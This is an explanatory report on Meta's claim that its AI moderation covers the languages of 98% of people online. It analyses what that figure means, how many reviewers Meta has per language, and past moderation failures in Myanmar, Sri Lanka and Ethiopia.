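# Meta's AI content moderation in the languages of 98% of people online

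## What did Meta announce, and how does its moderation work?

Meta, the American company that owns Facebook, Instagram and Threads, looks for posts, advertisements and accounts that break its rules and acts against them. Outsiders mostly call this work content moderation, while Meta mostly calls it content enforcement. Software does most of it, and thousands of human reviewers do the rest. Some of the reviewers work for third-party vendors, which are outside companies such as Accenture that review content under contract. This system has served some languages better than others. An under-served language is one whose speakers get little moderation, from people or software, for the amount they post.

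Meta (2026) announced on 19 March that more advanced AI systems would take on much of this work. In the announcement's only sentence about languages, Meta says the new technology "can do all of this in languages spoken by 98% of people online". Meta had previously covered about 80 languages. Language coverage, the set of languages a company says its system handles, does not measure accuracy, since a system can handle a language badly. Meta has not published a list of the languages, and the 98% is a share of people online, not of languages.

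"All of this" refers to a list of early test results. The systems stopped attempts to steal login details, found accounts that impersonated celebrities, caught sexual solicitation, and detected a hijacked account and a fake online shop. The list does not include hate speech, bullying or incitement to violence, where the decision often depends on how a particular community uses a word.

Meta also claimed that the systems can "increase capacity in any language based on need", but did not say how it measures need. Adding human reviewers means finding and training people who read the language, so software that can be redirected to another language within days would be a real change. Meta further said the systems can adapt to regional slang, code words and emoji meanings as these change. Its companion page, *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), gives only one example of such nuance,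 the fake shop again. The AI recognised it from a real logo, unusually low prices and a suspicious web address, which is decent evidence that the systems can detect fraud but hardly any evidence that they can interpret slang.

Meta announced a plan, backed by early tests, to deploy the systems "over the next few years", each one only after it had consistently performed better than current methods. Before deployment, Meta compares a system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers. Meta did not specify whether a system must do better in that comparison in every language or only overall. A system could pass on average and still do worse than the old methods in a small language.

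It is less clear how far the change has gone since. The companion page describes Meta as "experimenting", while Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), dated the same day, describes the company as beginning to deploy the new systems. In June, people with knowledge of the plans told the *Financial Times* that AI had already replaced about half of human review requests this year, according to a Chinese summary, 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026). Yet in a statement reproduced in late November in Dupré's *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (2026), Meta still said it had begun "experimenting" earlier in the year. Most likely, the new systems already do a great deal of work on some kinds of content, but the transition is unfinished.

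### Classifiers and large language models

Meta's older detection software consists largely of classifiers, which are AI models that score how likely a post is to break one particular rule. To make a classifier for hate speech, engineers train it on many posts that reviewers have marked as hate speech or as harmless, and it learns the patterns that separate them. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes a process in which the classifier only makes the prediction. Separate software then deletes the post, demotes it so that fewer people see it, or sends it to a reviewer. A new classifier starts with low confidence and improves after "learning from thousands of human decisions".

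Those thousands of decisions are hard to collect for small languages. A low-resource language has little digital text, or few labelled examples, for training an AI system. Many low-resource languages are also under-served, but a language with a large press and millions of web pages can still get very few reviewers.

The newer tools run on large language models, as Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported. A large language model, or LLM, is a general model trained on vast amounts of text, usually in many languages. Engineers can give it a post and a written rule, such as the one on selling firearms, and ask whether the post breaks the rule. They do not first need thousands of labelled firearms posts in each language. The model still needs enough text to learn each language, so a shortage of text remains a problem even where a shortage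 of labels matters less.

Meta was already using LLMs in a narrower role before the March announcement. During 2025, they removed posts from human review queues when the company was sure there was no violation, according to EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*.

### One post's way through the system

Suppose that someone writes a Facebook post in Georgian containing a word that may be a slur against an ethnic minority.

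The post falls under the Community Standards, Meta's written rules. These are the same worldwide, and Meta said the new AI would not change them. But some of the material for applying them is local. Meta's *How We Create and Use Market-Specific Slur Lists* describes separate lists of forbidden words for each "market", meaning a region or community. Meta keeps the lists separate because a word can be an insult in one country and harmless in another that shares the language. To add a word, regional staff collect and assess at least 50 pieces of content that contain it. They review the lists once a year.

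A single mistake in such a list can affect several accounts. Meta wrongly listed the Turkish phrase "İngiliz uşağı", roughly "servant of the British", and removed posts from three media organisations' accounts. The posts had drawn more than 1.1 million views. One outlet could not publish anything new for 24 hours, and another could not use live video for three days. Meta reversed the removals only after the Oversight Board, an independent body that Meta set up to rule on individual cases, selected them for review.

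The next step is proactive detection, in which software looks for violations before any user reports them. Some of this software compares posts with material that Meta has already removed, and for a copied image the language of the caption may matter little. Language matters a great deal for new text, because a model that reads Georgian poorly will score Georgian posts unreliably. As of October 2023, according to Meta's *How technology detects violations*, software was the first to find more than 90% of the content that Meta acted on in most categories. Meta has since changed what the software looks for.

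In January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that its filters, which had scanned for any policy violation, would now focus on illegal and high-severity content. For milder violations, Meta would wait for someone to report the post. Tech Policy Press' *An Advocate’s Guide to Automated Content Moderation* quotes his further promise that the filters would "require much higher confidence before taking down content". High-severity content includes terrorism, child sexual exploitation, drugs, fraud and scams. Hateful conduct seems to fall outside this category in ordinary times, since Meta's *Human rights report* for 2025 lists proactive detection of hateful conduct among the measures that Meta may switch on by default in countries in conflict or crisis, as it did in Libya.

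Removals fell sharply in early 2025, when Meta acted on 3.4 million pieces of hateful content on Facebook, the lowest figure since 2018, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*. Part of that drop must come from Meta loosening its rules in the same month to allow more argument about immigration and gender. If the filters mainly target severe content, extending them to more languages will mainly catch severe content in those languages. Meta may still not act on the Georgian slur until a reader reports it.

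So any action on the post now depends on someone who reads Georgian, objects to it and knows how to report it. The AI support assistant that Meta launched in the same March announcement can take reports in every language that Facebook and Instagram support "for support topics". Meta described that set of languages separately from the 98%. A report does not guarantee human review. Meta explained in 2024 that where its software can analyse a reported post, it determines automatically whether to act on the report.

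Posts that need human review go into a queue whose ranking takes account of how much harm they could do, how fast they are spreading and how likely they are to break the rules. This probably disadvantages small language communities in two ways. A model estimates the likelihood of a violation, and it may be weak in their language. A post that only a few hundred thousand people can read also has less room to spread.

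A reviewer then decides. Software routes each post by language and country. Language usually counts more, so a French post written in Argentina goes to a queue for French-speaking markets. Posts that mix languages are harder to place. This practice, called code-mixing, is common in much of the world and often involves a borrowed script. Meta's software flags a slur even when it is in a different language from the rest of the post. Reviewers who are unsure can pass the case to specialists, according to Meta's *How review teams work*. Reviewers' instructions may not be in the language of the posts they judge. In a 2022 decision on Arabic slurs, the Oversight Board criticised Meta for giving moderators English guidance for posts in other languages and recommended translating it into the Arabic dialects they use.

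Reviewers mark which policy a post breaks, and these labels also help train the models, according to Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review*. A language with few reviewers gets few labels, so its classifiers stay weak.

If the reviewer removes the post, the author may receive a strike. According to Meta's *Restricting accounts*, a first strike on Facebook usually brings only a warning, and the next five can block features such as posting in groups. The seventh stops the author from posting anything for a day. From the tenth, the ban lasts 30 days, and Meta disables accounts that keep breaking its rules after that. Strikes expire after a year. For the worst content, such as child sexual exploitation, Meta may disable an account after a single violation. If the author looks up these rules in Georgian, Meta's *Counting strikes* page opens with a notice that the content is not yet available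 in Georgian and continues in English.

A user whose post is removed can appeal. Human reviewers have usually handled appeals, according to 凤凰网科技. If Meta finds it made a mistake, it restores the post and cancels the strike. People who break certain rules for the first time can instead clear the warning by completing a short lesson, as Meta's *Creating Opportunities to Remove Strikes through Policy Education* describes.

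Meta's promises for the future are narrower than that. It says that people will continue to write the policies and will design, train and evaluate the AI. In individual cases, it says people will still make the final ruling on appeals against disabled accounts and decide when to inform the police where the law requires it. These are examples and may not be a full list, but they don't include appeals over a single removed post. Even the promise about disabled accounts is in dispute. Constantin (2026) reported in July, in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, that the only way to appeal a wrongful ban is often through more AI.

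A post's author can make a final appeal to the Oversight Board after exhausting Meta's own appeals and obtaining a reference number. The Board chooses which cases to hear. According to Meta's *How to appeal to the Oversight Board*, people can also appeal when Meta leaves up someone else's post that they wanted removed. Meta must follow the Board's rulings on individual posts but not its wider recommendations.

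### Precision, recall and prevalence

Moderation can fail through over-enforcement, which is removing posts that the rules allow, or under-enforcement, which is leaving up posts that the rules forbid. The Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* warns that poor command of a language can cause both. Describing how well a system works therefore takes more than one number.

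Suppose Meta removes 100 posts in some language in a week, and 91 of them broke the rules. Its precision, the share of enforcement actions that were correct, is 91%, and nine posts were wrongly removed. If 200 posts in that language broke the rules that week, Meta caught 91 of the 200. Its recall, the share of all violating content that it catches, is 45.5%, and 109 violating posts stayed up. The 200 is invented, but 91% is roughly the average precision that Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives for Facebook worldwide at the end of June 2026. Recall is harder to measure than precision because it requires an estimate of how many violations were missed.

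Precision and recall tend to move in opposite directions. If Meta demands more confidence before it acts, it might remove only 50 of those posts and be right about 48, which would raise precision to 96% and lower recall to 24%. Meta made this kind of trade when it raised its threshold in January 2025. It later reported a drop in errors, and Social Media Today pointed out that a company that removes far less will make fewer mistakes.

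Prevalence is the estimated share of content views that go to violating content. Meta's *Q3 2022 Integrity and Safety Reports* (2022) calls it the best answer to the question of how safe the platform is. For adult nudity and sexual activity on Facebook, it was 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026, or seven to eight views in every 10,000. Because prevalence counts views, a language with few speakers barely affects the worldwide figure, even if the people who read it see a lot of violating content.

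Meta estimates prevalence by labelling samples of content for violations, according to its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024). The result depends on who does the labelling. The prevalence of nudity on Instagram appeared to rise from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025, which Meta attributed to changes in how it trained reviewers and organised their work. In the same March update, the company said it was now also using AI to help measure prevalence and that its next reports would reflect this.

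## What does "languages spoken by 98% of people online" mean?

A company can reach 98% of people online and still leave out most of the world's languages, because a few languages have hundreds of millions of speakers each, while thousands have only a few thousand. Some writers have confused the share of people with a share of languages. *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, by the Oversight Board's four co-chairs (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues), restates the claim as "98% of the languages spoken by people online". Brandspur, a Nigerian business site, made the same mistake in *Meta Rolls Out Advanced AI Tools To Strengthen User Support* (2026).

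The languages spoken by 98% of people online number between about 100 and about 900, depending on how Meta counts. That is far fewer than 98% of the languages used online. Ethnologue, a catalogue of the world's languages, lists 7,170 living ones, and if people use only half of those online, 98% of that half would still be about 3,500.

The remaining 2% is about 126 million people, roughly as many as speak Japanese as their first language. ITU (2026), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, estimates that 6.3 billion people use the internet this year. When Meta made its announcement in March, the agency's latest estimate was 6 billion, 2% of which is 120 million.

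### How many languages reach 98% of people?

Ethnologue's 2017 table *Summary by language size* sorts languages by their number of first-language speakers. Eight languages with more than 100 million speakers each account for 41% of the world's people. It takes 90 languages to reach 80%, 397 to reach 94% and 1,353 to reach almost 99%. The 98% mark therefore falls among languages with between 100,000 and a million speakers. Reaching it would take roughly the 900 largest languages, which is only about one language in eight. The 900 is an interpolation, but the true number must lie between 397 and 1,353.

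According to ITU, 93% of people in high-income countries use the internet, compared with 32% in low-income countries. Speakers of large languages and of the languages of rich countries are therefore overrepresented online, so fewer than 900 languages should be enough to cover 98% of people online.

The Observatory of Linguistic and Cultural Diversity in the Internet (OBDILCI), a research group, tries to count only the speakers who are online. In its *Indicators for the Presence of Languages in the Internet* (2025), ten languages account for 61% of them. The group's full model includes 361 languages, each with at least a million first-language speakers. According to an OBDILCI presentation, these account for 97.4% of online speakers; thousands of smaller languages account for the other 2.6%. To reach 98%, Meta would need to cover all 361 languages plus perhaps another 90, or about 450 in all.

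OBDILCI gives its figures a margin of error of 20% either way. They are probably also biased, because OBDILCI counts connected speakers by combining Ethnologue's speaker numbers with the percentage of people online in each country (Pimienta 2022, *Resource*). This method applies the same national average to a farmer who speaks a minority language and an office worker in the capital, although ITU finds that 82% of urban residents are online against 63% of rural ones. If speakers of small languages live mostly in rural areas, OBDILCI overstates their share of internet users, and fewer than 450 languages are needed to cover 98% of people online.

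"People online" also includes people Meta hardly serves. China blocks Facebook and Instagram, yet Chinese speakers make up nearly 18% of OBDILCI's connected speakers. They raise the percentage without giving Meta many posts to moderate. Excluding them would raise the uncovered share from 2% to about 2.4%, assuming the uncovered people live elsewhere.

### Who counts as a speaker?

Someone in Peru might speak Quechua as a first language and also speak Spanish. If Meta counts only first languages, its systems cover this person only if they can handle Quechua. OBDILCI counts the person twice, once under each language. But Meta may count anyone who speaks at least one language on its list, in which case Spanish is enough. If every Quechua speaker online also speaks Spanish, all of them would then count as covered, even if Meta's systems could not handle Quechua at all.

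Meta has not said which rule it used. Its wording best fits the loosest one, since a bilingual Quechua speaker does speak Spanish. An older figure also supports this reading. Meta reported in *Investing in technology* (2022) that people post on its platforms in more than 160 languages. By Ethnologue's table, the 160 largest languages are the first languages of only about 87% of the world's people. If Meta now counts only first languages, its systems would have to handle several times 160 languages to reach 98%. That is possible, but a looser count is the simpler explanation.

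Under a loose count, a few dozen languages cover most people online. A market research firm that advises companies on translation has published such estimates for years. Common Sense Advisory's *Multilingual Web Presence Required as Total Global Economic Potential Reaches US$45 Trillion* (2013) found that 14 languages reached just over 80% of the online population. CSA Research's *Global Digital Economic Opportunity Reaches US$58.9 Trillion Addressable Through 139 Languages Online* (2017) found that 31 languages reached 97% of online spending power, and 54 reached 99%. Spending power is concentrated in the languages of rich countries, so reaching 98% of people would take more languages than reaching 98% of spending power. About 100 is a plausible guess.

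The rule also changes who the missing 2%, or 126 million people, are. If Meta counts first languages, they are people whose mother tongue is not on the list, many of whom could post in another language. If Meta counts everyone who speaks at least one listed language, they are people who speak none, and the 98% includes others whose mother tongue is missing. The 100 largest languages are the first languages of about 81% of the world's people, so a list of 100 could leave out the mother tongues of several hundred million people online, perhaps as many as a billion.

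Some people whose mother tongue isn't covered will post in a covered language anyway. OBDILCI cites research that people prefer their mother tongue online when there is content in it, but readily use a second language when there is not. But many people who know a covered language still post in one that isn't. *Facebook's flood of languages leaves it struggling to monitor content* (Fick and Dave, 2019), a Reuters report, gives an estimate from Mohammed Saneem, who supervised Fiji's elections, that half of the Fijians on Facebook wrote in English and half in Fijian. Counting every Fijian who knows English as covered would overlook the posts in Fijian, which Facebook did not support. Racist comments spread in Fijian during the November 2018 election, and Saneem assigned a member of staff to email posts and translations to a Facebook employee in Singapore. Facebook said it had not asked for the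 translations.

The percentage also depends on what Meta counts as one language. Ethnologue divides Arabic into many languages, 19 of them with at least a million speakers, and Chinese into 13 or more. OBDILCI counts Arabic as one language and Chinese as another. A company that does the same can add all 295 million first-language speakers of Arabic to its total, including 23 million speakers of Moroccan Arabic, even if it has only checked that its system can process standard written Arabic.

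### What were the "around 80 languages"?

Meta's older figure of 80 counts languages rather than people, so comparing it with the 98% doesn't show how much coverage has grown. Meta also didn't say whether people or software had covered those 80 languages.

The number closely matches Meta's count of the languages its human reviewers work in. According to an undated Meta page, more than 15,000 reviewers examine content in "more than 80 languages". The count has grown from over 50, the figure Facebook reported in December 2018 and Meta still reported in January 2022 (Meta, 2022).

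Meta's published language counts for its software are different. Facebook told Reuters in April 2019 that its automated tools could identify hate speech in about 30 languages. Facebook's *Community Standards report* (2019) put the number at 40 by November. It had barely changed two years later, when a spokesperson told the Indian news agency IANS (2021) that the company's technology proactively detected violations in over 40 languages. In December 2021, Meta introduced Few-Shot Learner, a system that needs far fewer labelled examples than an ordinary classifier. Meta's *Our New AI System to Help Tackle Harmful Content* (2021) says it "can be used in more than 100 languages". Meta didn't list those languages either, as VOI's *Meta Creates The Most Different AI, Can Quickly Detect Malicious Content* (2021) pointed out.

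So the 80 most likely refers to the languages Meta's reviewers covered, although this is an inference from matching numbers. Meta may instead have extended its hate-speech classifiers from 40 languages to 80 after 2021, or the 80 may be the languages in which it had both reviewers and classifiers. Those two sets would overlap because classifiers learn from reviewers' decisions. The 80 is less likely to be the total for all of Meta's software, since Few-Shot Learner alone covered more than 100 languages.

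If the 80 refers to reviewers, Meta has compared the languages its staff could read with the languages its new software can process, which are different standards. Meta said in 2022 that it routed a Tagalog post to a reviewer who spoke Tagalog, and that reviewers had to be proficient in the language and know the culture. It has not said what a model must be able to do in Tagalog before Meta counts the language as covered. The comparison would also overstate the growth in automated coverage, since some of the languages beyond the 80 would already have had some automated moderation in 2021.

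### What does it take to cover a language?

A company could truthfully claim to "cover" a language in several senses, some much more demanding than others. For Luganda, a widely used language of Uganda that Facebook did not officially support in 2019, the claim could mean that software can recognise that a post is in Luganda, translate it, or apply a rule to it, such as the ban on threats. It could also mean that someone has tested how often the software applies that rule correctly in Luganda and decided that the result is good enough.

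The number of languages that qualify falls quickly as the requirement rises. In its human rights report for 2025, Meta acknowledges that some languages and dialects may be harder to moderate than others. As an example of its response, it cites Omnilingual ASR, a set of speech recognition models for more than 1,600 languages, 500 of them low-resource. If those are mostly the world's larger languages, they would cover more than 98% of people under any counting rule. But speech recognition only turns the speech in a video into text, and another system still has to determine whether the speaker is threatening someone.

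Meta's moderation coverage depends on the rule as well as the language, so a single total doesn't show how coverage varies. Meta AI's *The shift to generalized AI to better identify violating content* (November 2021) described a system that could translate a post into a "supported language" when it lacked training examples in the original. Its example was Spanish, a widely spoken language. The company might have plenty of Spanish examples of hate speech but too few of bullying. In 2019, Facebook's hate-speech tools worked in about 30 languages, while its tools for terrorist propaganda worked in 19. For other rules, language matters little. Meta has allowed reviewers anywhere in the world to judge adult nudity, so it could enforce that rule on photos from people whose language none of its staff could read.

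The languages of the apps' menus are a poor guide to which languages Meta's reviewers speak or its rules are available in. Fick and Dave found in 2019 that Facebook offered menus and prompts in 111 languages, while its reviewers spoke about 50 and its written rules were available in 41. Someone could use Facebook in Amharic, look up what it prohibited and get the answer in English. At least 652 million people spoke a language that had menus but no translated rules. Another 230 million or more spoke one of 31 widely used languages that had no official support, although people were posting in them. Facebook said it decided case by case whether to translate the rules, depending on whether a language had a "critical mass" of use, but it had no specific number for this. The rules were still missing in about half of the roughly 110 supported languages in October 2021, according to JURIST's *Facebook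 employees warned for years that company failed to police abusive content* (2021).

Facebook also had reviewers for Somali but had not translated its rules into the language, which is easier than providing reviewers. Even with those reviewers, Somali posts celebrating the militant group al-Shabaab stayed up for months.

The March claim is fairly demanding by these standards, because the tasks Meta listed involve applying rules, not just recognising or translating a language. But Meta did not say how accurately the systems had to apply those rules in each language.

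### What can the step from 80 languages add?

How much the expansion adds depends mostly on the counting rule. One can estimate this roughly by assuming that the old list contained the 80 largest languages and that Meta added the next largest until it reached 98%.

The 80 largest languages are the first languages of about 78% of the world's people, according to Ethnologue's figures. FUNREDES's *Indicators of Languages in the Internet* (2022), an earlier edition of the OBDILCI data, gives 30 languages a combined share of about 77% of speakers who are online. The last of the 30, Azerbaijani, has a third of a percentage point. If the next 50 languages average a fifth of a point each, 80 languages would cover about 87%. If people count as covered when they speak at least one of the languages, 80 may already cover 95% or more, though that is a guess based on CSA Research's figures.

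| Who counts as covered | Reached by 80 languages | Languages needed for 98% | Languages added | People added, of 6.3 billion online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People whose first language is on the list (Ethnologue, whole world) | about 78% | about 900 | about 820 | about 1.2 billion |
| Speakers of each language, with bilingual people counted under both (OBDILCI, online only) | about 87% | about 450 | about 370 | about 700 million |
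| People who speak any language on the list (a guess) | 95% or more | about 100 | about 20 | up to 190 million |

The 1.2 billion figure is too high because it is based on the mix of languages in the whole world, not just among people online. The language counts are minimums, since a list that leaves out some large languages needs more small ones to reach the same share of people. Meta called the new coverage "far beyond" the old, which would be an odd description of 20 extra languages. Meta may well cover a few hundred languages and have counted people loosely. If so, few people would be getting coverage in a language they speak for the first time, but many more would be getting it in their mother tongue.

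The old list probably wasn't the 80 largest languages, either. In 2019, Facebook was helping to expand internet access in Uganda and the Democratic Republic of Congo but didn't officially support Luganda or Kituba, both widely used there. If the list left out languages that large, it covered fewer people than assumed in the table, and the new systems could add more.

The share of people online whose languages Meta covers will probably fall unless it keeps adding languages. ITU's estimate of the number of people online rose by 200 million between 2025 and 2026, which is more than the number of people in the uncovered 2%. OBDILCI estimates that only 36% of speakers of African languages are connected, compared with 64% for all languages, so many people whose languages have had little support have yet to come online.

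## How thin was moderation in under-served languages before?

A language on Meta's old list of about 80 could have thousands of reviewers or just one. In the first half of 2025, 3,045 people reviewed posts in Spanish, three in Latvian and one in Maltese. Meta reports these figures because European law requires it to. There are no figures for most of the world's smaller languages, and much of what outsiders know about moderation in them comes from inquiries into violence that had already happened.

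### Counting reviewers

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to report how many moderators they have for each official EU language. In *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* (2025), Manuel Tonneau and colleagues compared six companies using their reports from summer 2023 to autumn 2024.

A count of moderators means little without the amount of content in their language, which the companies do not report. The researchers therefore estimated it for X, formerly Twitter, from 375 million tweets from one day in September 2022, and for YouTube from a random sample of about 26,000 videos. Software identified the language of each item, and the researchers corrected its errors against native speakers' judgements, according to a summary of *Language Disparities*. They then divided the number of moderators in each language by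 the amount of content and compared the result with that for English.

On X, Portuguese had 9% as many moderators as English for the same amount of content, and Spanish and Arabic each had 7%. X employed 27 moderators for every million daily posts in English, according to The Media Leader's *Social platforms' 'language blind spots' in content moderation bring brand safety concerns*, so Spanish and Arabic each had about two. The gap was smaller on YouTube, where the three languages averaged 55% of the English level and most other European languages exceeded it.

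These estimates are rough, since a language with 0.1% of YouTube's content would appear only about 26 times in a sample of 26,000 videos. The researchers also didn't establish that English had enough moderators. But sampling error can hardly explain a gap of more than tenfold on X for Spanish and Portuguese, which have hundreds of millions of speakers and plenty of text for training software.

The study has no such ratios for Meta, because the researchers did not estimate how much people post in each language on Facebook and Instagram. Its only finding about Meta is that the company had at least some moderators for nearly every official EU language. X had none for the national languages of 16 million of its EU users.

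Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) allows a cruder comparison. It lists reviewers by language for Facebook and Instagram together, and monthly users by country for Facebook alone. Dividing users by reviewers gives some idea of the workload.

| Language | Reviewers | Facebook users where it is the main language | Reviewers per million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Croatian | 56 | 2.3 million | 24 |
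| Slovak | 69 | 3.3 million | 21 |
| German | 635 | 37.1 million (Germany and Austria) | 17 |
| Italian | 343 | 36.5 million | 9 |
| Romanian | 84 | 12.6 million | 7 |
| Polish | 135 | 24.5 million | 6 |
| Danish | 23 | 4.4 million | 5 |
| Latvian | 3 | 1.1 million | 3 |

Croatian had about nine times as many reviewers per user as Latvian. That may be partly because people who read Croatian can usually read Serbian and Bosnian, and many people in Latvia post in Russian. But Latvian and Estonian had only three reviewers each, and keeping one on duty around the clock takes at least four full-time people, since a week has 168 hours. Meta says in the same report that its team reviews content "24/7 in over 80 languages", which can't mean that someone who reads each language is always at work.

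About two thirds of the reviewers on the list (5,199 of 7,932) worked in Spanish or Portuguese. Meta says its teams for these languages provide global coverage, so most of them presumably handle posts from Latin America. The resulting ratio of 276 reviewers per million Facebook users in Portugal therefore probably overstates how many work on posts from that country. Meta also has about 4,600 reviewers worldwide who check material such as nudity in any language.

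The counts have since become harder to compare. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) points out that Meta's report for the second half of 2025 listed every moderator as proficient in English, though only 4% worked exclusively in it. A moderator who reads several languages can now be counted under each. The total number of moderators for the EU fell from about 7,700 to about 5,900 in the report for the first half of 2026, according to Social Media Today.

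Outside the EU, Meta publishes very little about the languages its moderators speak. Meta says its report for Türkiye describes the staff who moderate content there and their linguistic expertise. Before a Turkish election, the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 asked Meta for a more specific figure, the number of its moderators who were native speakers of Turkish and of the country's minority languages. Meta's *Regulatory and Other Transparency Reports* page has no reports for any country in Africa, the Arab world or Southeast Asia. Its only South Asian entry is a monthly report for India, which covers complaints and removals. Some shareholders proposed that Meta report how many moderators are fluent in local languages in its five largest markets outside the United States, according to Access Now, a digital rights group that supported the proposal.

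Twitter's larger staff of English moderators seems to have given English speakers little protection from hate speech. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) had native speakers label 540,000 tweets from the same day in September 2022. Five months later, 80% of the hateful ones were still online. The researchers also simulated a system in which software ranks tweets by likely hatefulness and reach, and moderators start at the top. With the staff Twitter had reported, this would have prevented a meaningful share of users' exposure to hate in English, French and German, while Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese "remained effectively unmoderated". In Twitter's actual removals, however, the researchers detected no difference between languages, and most hateful tweets stayed up in English too.

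### Myanmar, 2017–18

Facebook grew fast in Myanmar after mobile phones became affordable there around 2014, and many people used the internet mainly through Facebook. Steve Stecklow of Reuters reported in *Why Facebook is losing the war on hate speech in Myanmar* (2018) that only two of the people reviewing posts for Facebook in early 2015 could speak Burmese. By mid-2018, there were about 60 Burmese-speaking reviewers, employed through Accenture in Kuala Lumpur, for about 18 million users. Facebook had no staff in Myanmar.

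Facebook's software also handled Burmese poorly. Most phones in Myanmar displayed the language using Zawgyi, a local system that encodes letters differently from Unicode, the international standard. This made the text harder for Facebook's tools to process. Stecklow found a post that urged readers to kill the Muslims they saw. Facebook's translation feature translated part of it as "I shouldn't have a rainbow in Myanmar." An English-speaking reviewer who relied on that translation would have had no reason to remove the post.

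Reuters and researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, found more than 1,000 posts, comments and images on Facebook attacking the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, or other Muslims. Some had been online for as long as six years. Facebook also removed posts it should have left up. It had decided to remove "kalar", often used as a slur against Muslims, when people used it to attack someone, but the same syllables occur in harmless Burmese words, including one for a kind of pea. Facebook acknowledged in June 2017 that it had struggled to tell the uses apart.

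Two months later, Myanmar's army began a campaign of killing, rape and arson that drove more than 700,000 Rohingya into Bangladesh. United Nations investigators concluded in 2018 that Facebook had been a useful instrument for people spreading hate, and called its response slow and ineffective. They said that how far posts had led to violence still needed independent examination. The army would probably have acted without Facebook, but years of dehumanising posts probably affected how much of the public supported it.

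Users' reports were a poor substitute for reviewers and software. In September 2017, chain messages on Facebook's Messenger app warned Buddhists of an imminent Muslim attack, and Muslims of an imminent Buddhist one. Zuckerberg later cited the episode as an example of Facebook's systems detecting danger. Six Myanmar organisations replied in an open letter that they had found the messages themselves and alerted the company. By then, they said, the messages had spread for days. Zuckerberg apologised for not having made their role clear.

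In November 2018 Facebook published an assessment it had commissioned from BSR, a consultancy on business and human rights, and agreed that it had not done enough to stop people using the platform to incite violence. By the end of 2018 it had about 100 Burmese reviewers. Software, rather than user reports, first identified 63% of the hate speech Facebook acted on in Myanmar in the third quarter of 2018, up from 13% in the last quarter of 2017. Like Meta's other proactive rates, this figure leaves out hate speech that neither software nor users found. Even so, such quick progress suggests that the company could have started years earlier.

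### Sri Lanka, 2018

In Sri Lanka, the gap was in Sinhala, the language of the country's mostly Buddhist majority. Facebook commissioned an assessment from Article One, another human rights consultancy, and published a summary in 2020. Article One found that Facebook had two people reviewing content when anti-Muslim riots broke out in early 2018.

Part of the trouble began with a rumour that Muslims were secretly sterilising Sinhalese people. In the eastern town of Ampara, customers accused the owner of a Muslim restaurant of putting sterilisation pills in their food. He spoke little Sinhala, and a video of his confused answer appeared to show him admitting it. A mob beat him and attacked a mosque, while the video spread on Facebook. Amanda Taub and Max Fisher reported these events for *The New York Times* in *Where Countries Are Tinderboxes and Facebook Is a Match* (2018).

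The video was hard for any moderator to judge, since nothing in it breaks a rule unless the reviewer knows the rumour. Other posts were much easier to judge. In April 2018, Sri Lankan organisations wrote to Zuckerberg about a Sinhala post that called for the killing of all Muslims, including infants. A user had reported it, and Facebook had replied that it did not break any specific rule. A moderator who could read Sinhala would almost certainly have decided otherwise, so this is one of the clearest examples of harm caused by having too few moderators who know the language.

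In March, rioters around the city of Kandy burned Muslim homes, shops and mosques, and at least two people died. The government blocked Facebook and WhatsApp for about a week. Nobody knows how many of the attacks the posts caused, but people did use Facebook and WhatsApp to organise, so removing posts within hours, rather than a week later, could have made a difference.

Facebook apologised in 2020 for the human rights impacts of the misuse of its platform. It said it had by then hired more reviewers who knew Sinhala and Tamil, Sri Lanka's two main languages, and had software to detect hate speech in Sinhala.

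### Ethiopia, 2020–22

When war began in Ethiopia's Tigray region in November 2020, Facebook had already dealt with the violence in Myanmar and had a formal process for ranking countries by their risk of violence. It ranked Ethiopia near the top. Yet according to internal documents from 2020, it had no hate speech classifier for Amharic or Oromo, the country's two most widely spoken languages. Frances Haugen, a former employee, took these and thousands of other documents from the company, and Reuters reported on the missing classifiers in October 2021. That month, Haugen told the US Senate that Facebook's safety systems supported only two of Ethiopia's six main languages. These were presumably Amharic and Oromo, since Facebook said it had added classifiers for them by then, which would leave out Tigrinya, the main language of Tigray.

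Meta responded in November 2021 that it could review content in Amharic, Oromo, Somali and Tigrinya. It said it had acted on more than 92,000 pieces of hate speech in Ethiopia between May and October, and had found about 98% of them before anyone reported them. Meta did not say how many reviewers it had for each language or how much hate speech it had missed.

One case that Facebook's moderation missed is now the subject of a lawsuit. In October 2021, Facebook posts attacked Meareg Amare, a Tigrayan chemistry professor at Bahir Dar University. They included his name and photograph and falsely accused him of links to the rebels. His son Abrham reported them. On 3 November, gunmen shot Meareg outside his home. About a week later, Facebook told Abrham that it had removed one of the posts.

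Abrham Meareg sued Meta in Kenya's High Court in December 2022, together with Fisseha Tekle, an Ethiopian researcher at Amnesty International, and the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan legal organisation. They chose Kenya because reviewers for much of Africa, including Ethiopia, worked at a contractor's office in Nairobi. The plaintiffs want a fund of about $1.6 billion for victims, more reviewers for the region, and changes to the algorithm that decides what Facebook users see. Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no power over it because it is not registered there. In April 2025 the High Court ruled that it could hear the case.

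The plaintiffs' claim about Facebook's algorithm would apply even if the company had plenty of reviewers who read Amharic. If the ranking system spreads an inflammatory post because people react to it, the post may reach most of its readers before a reviewer sees it. Meta denies that it profits from hate. On the plaintiffs' account, hiring more reviewers would solve only part of the problem, though a reviewer who acted on Abrham's reports in October could still have removed the posts before his father's death.

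### Arabic and Hebrew, May 2021

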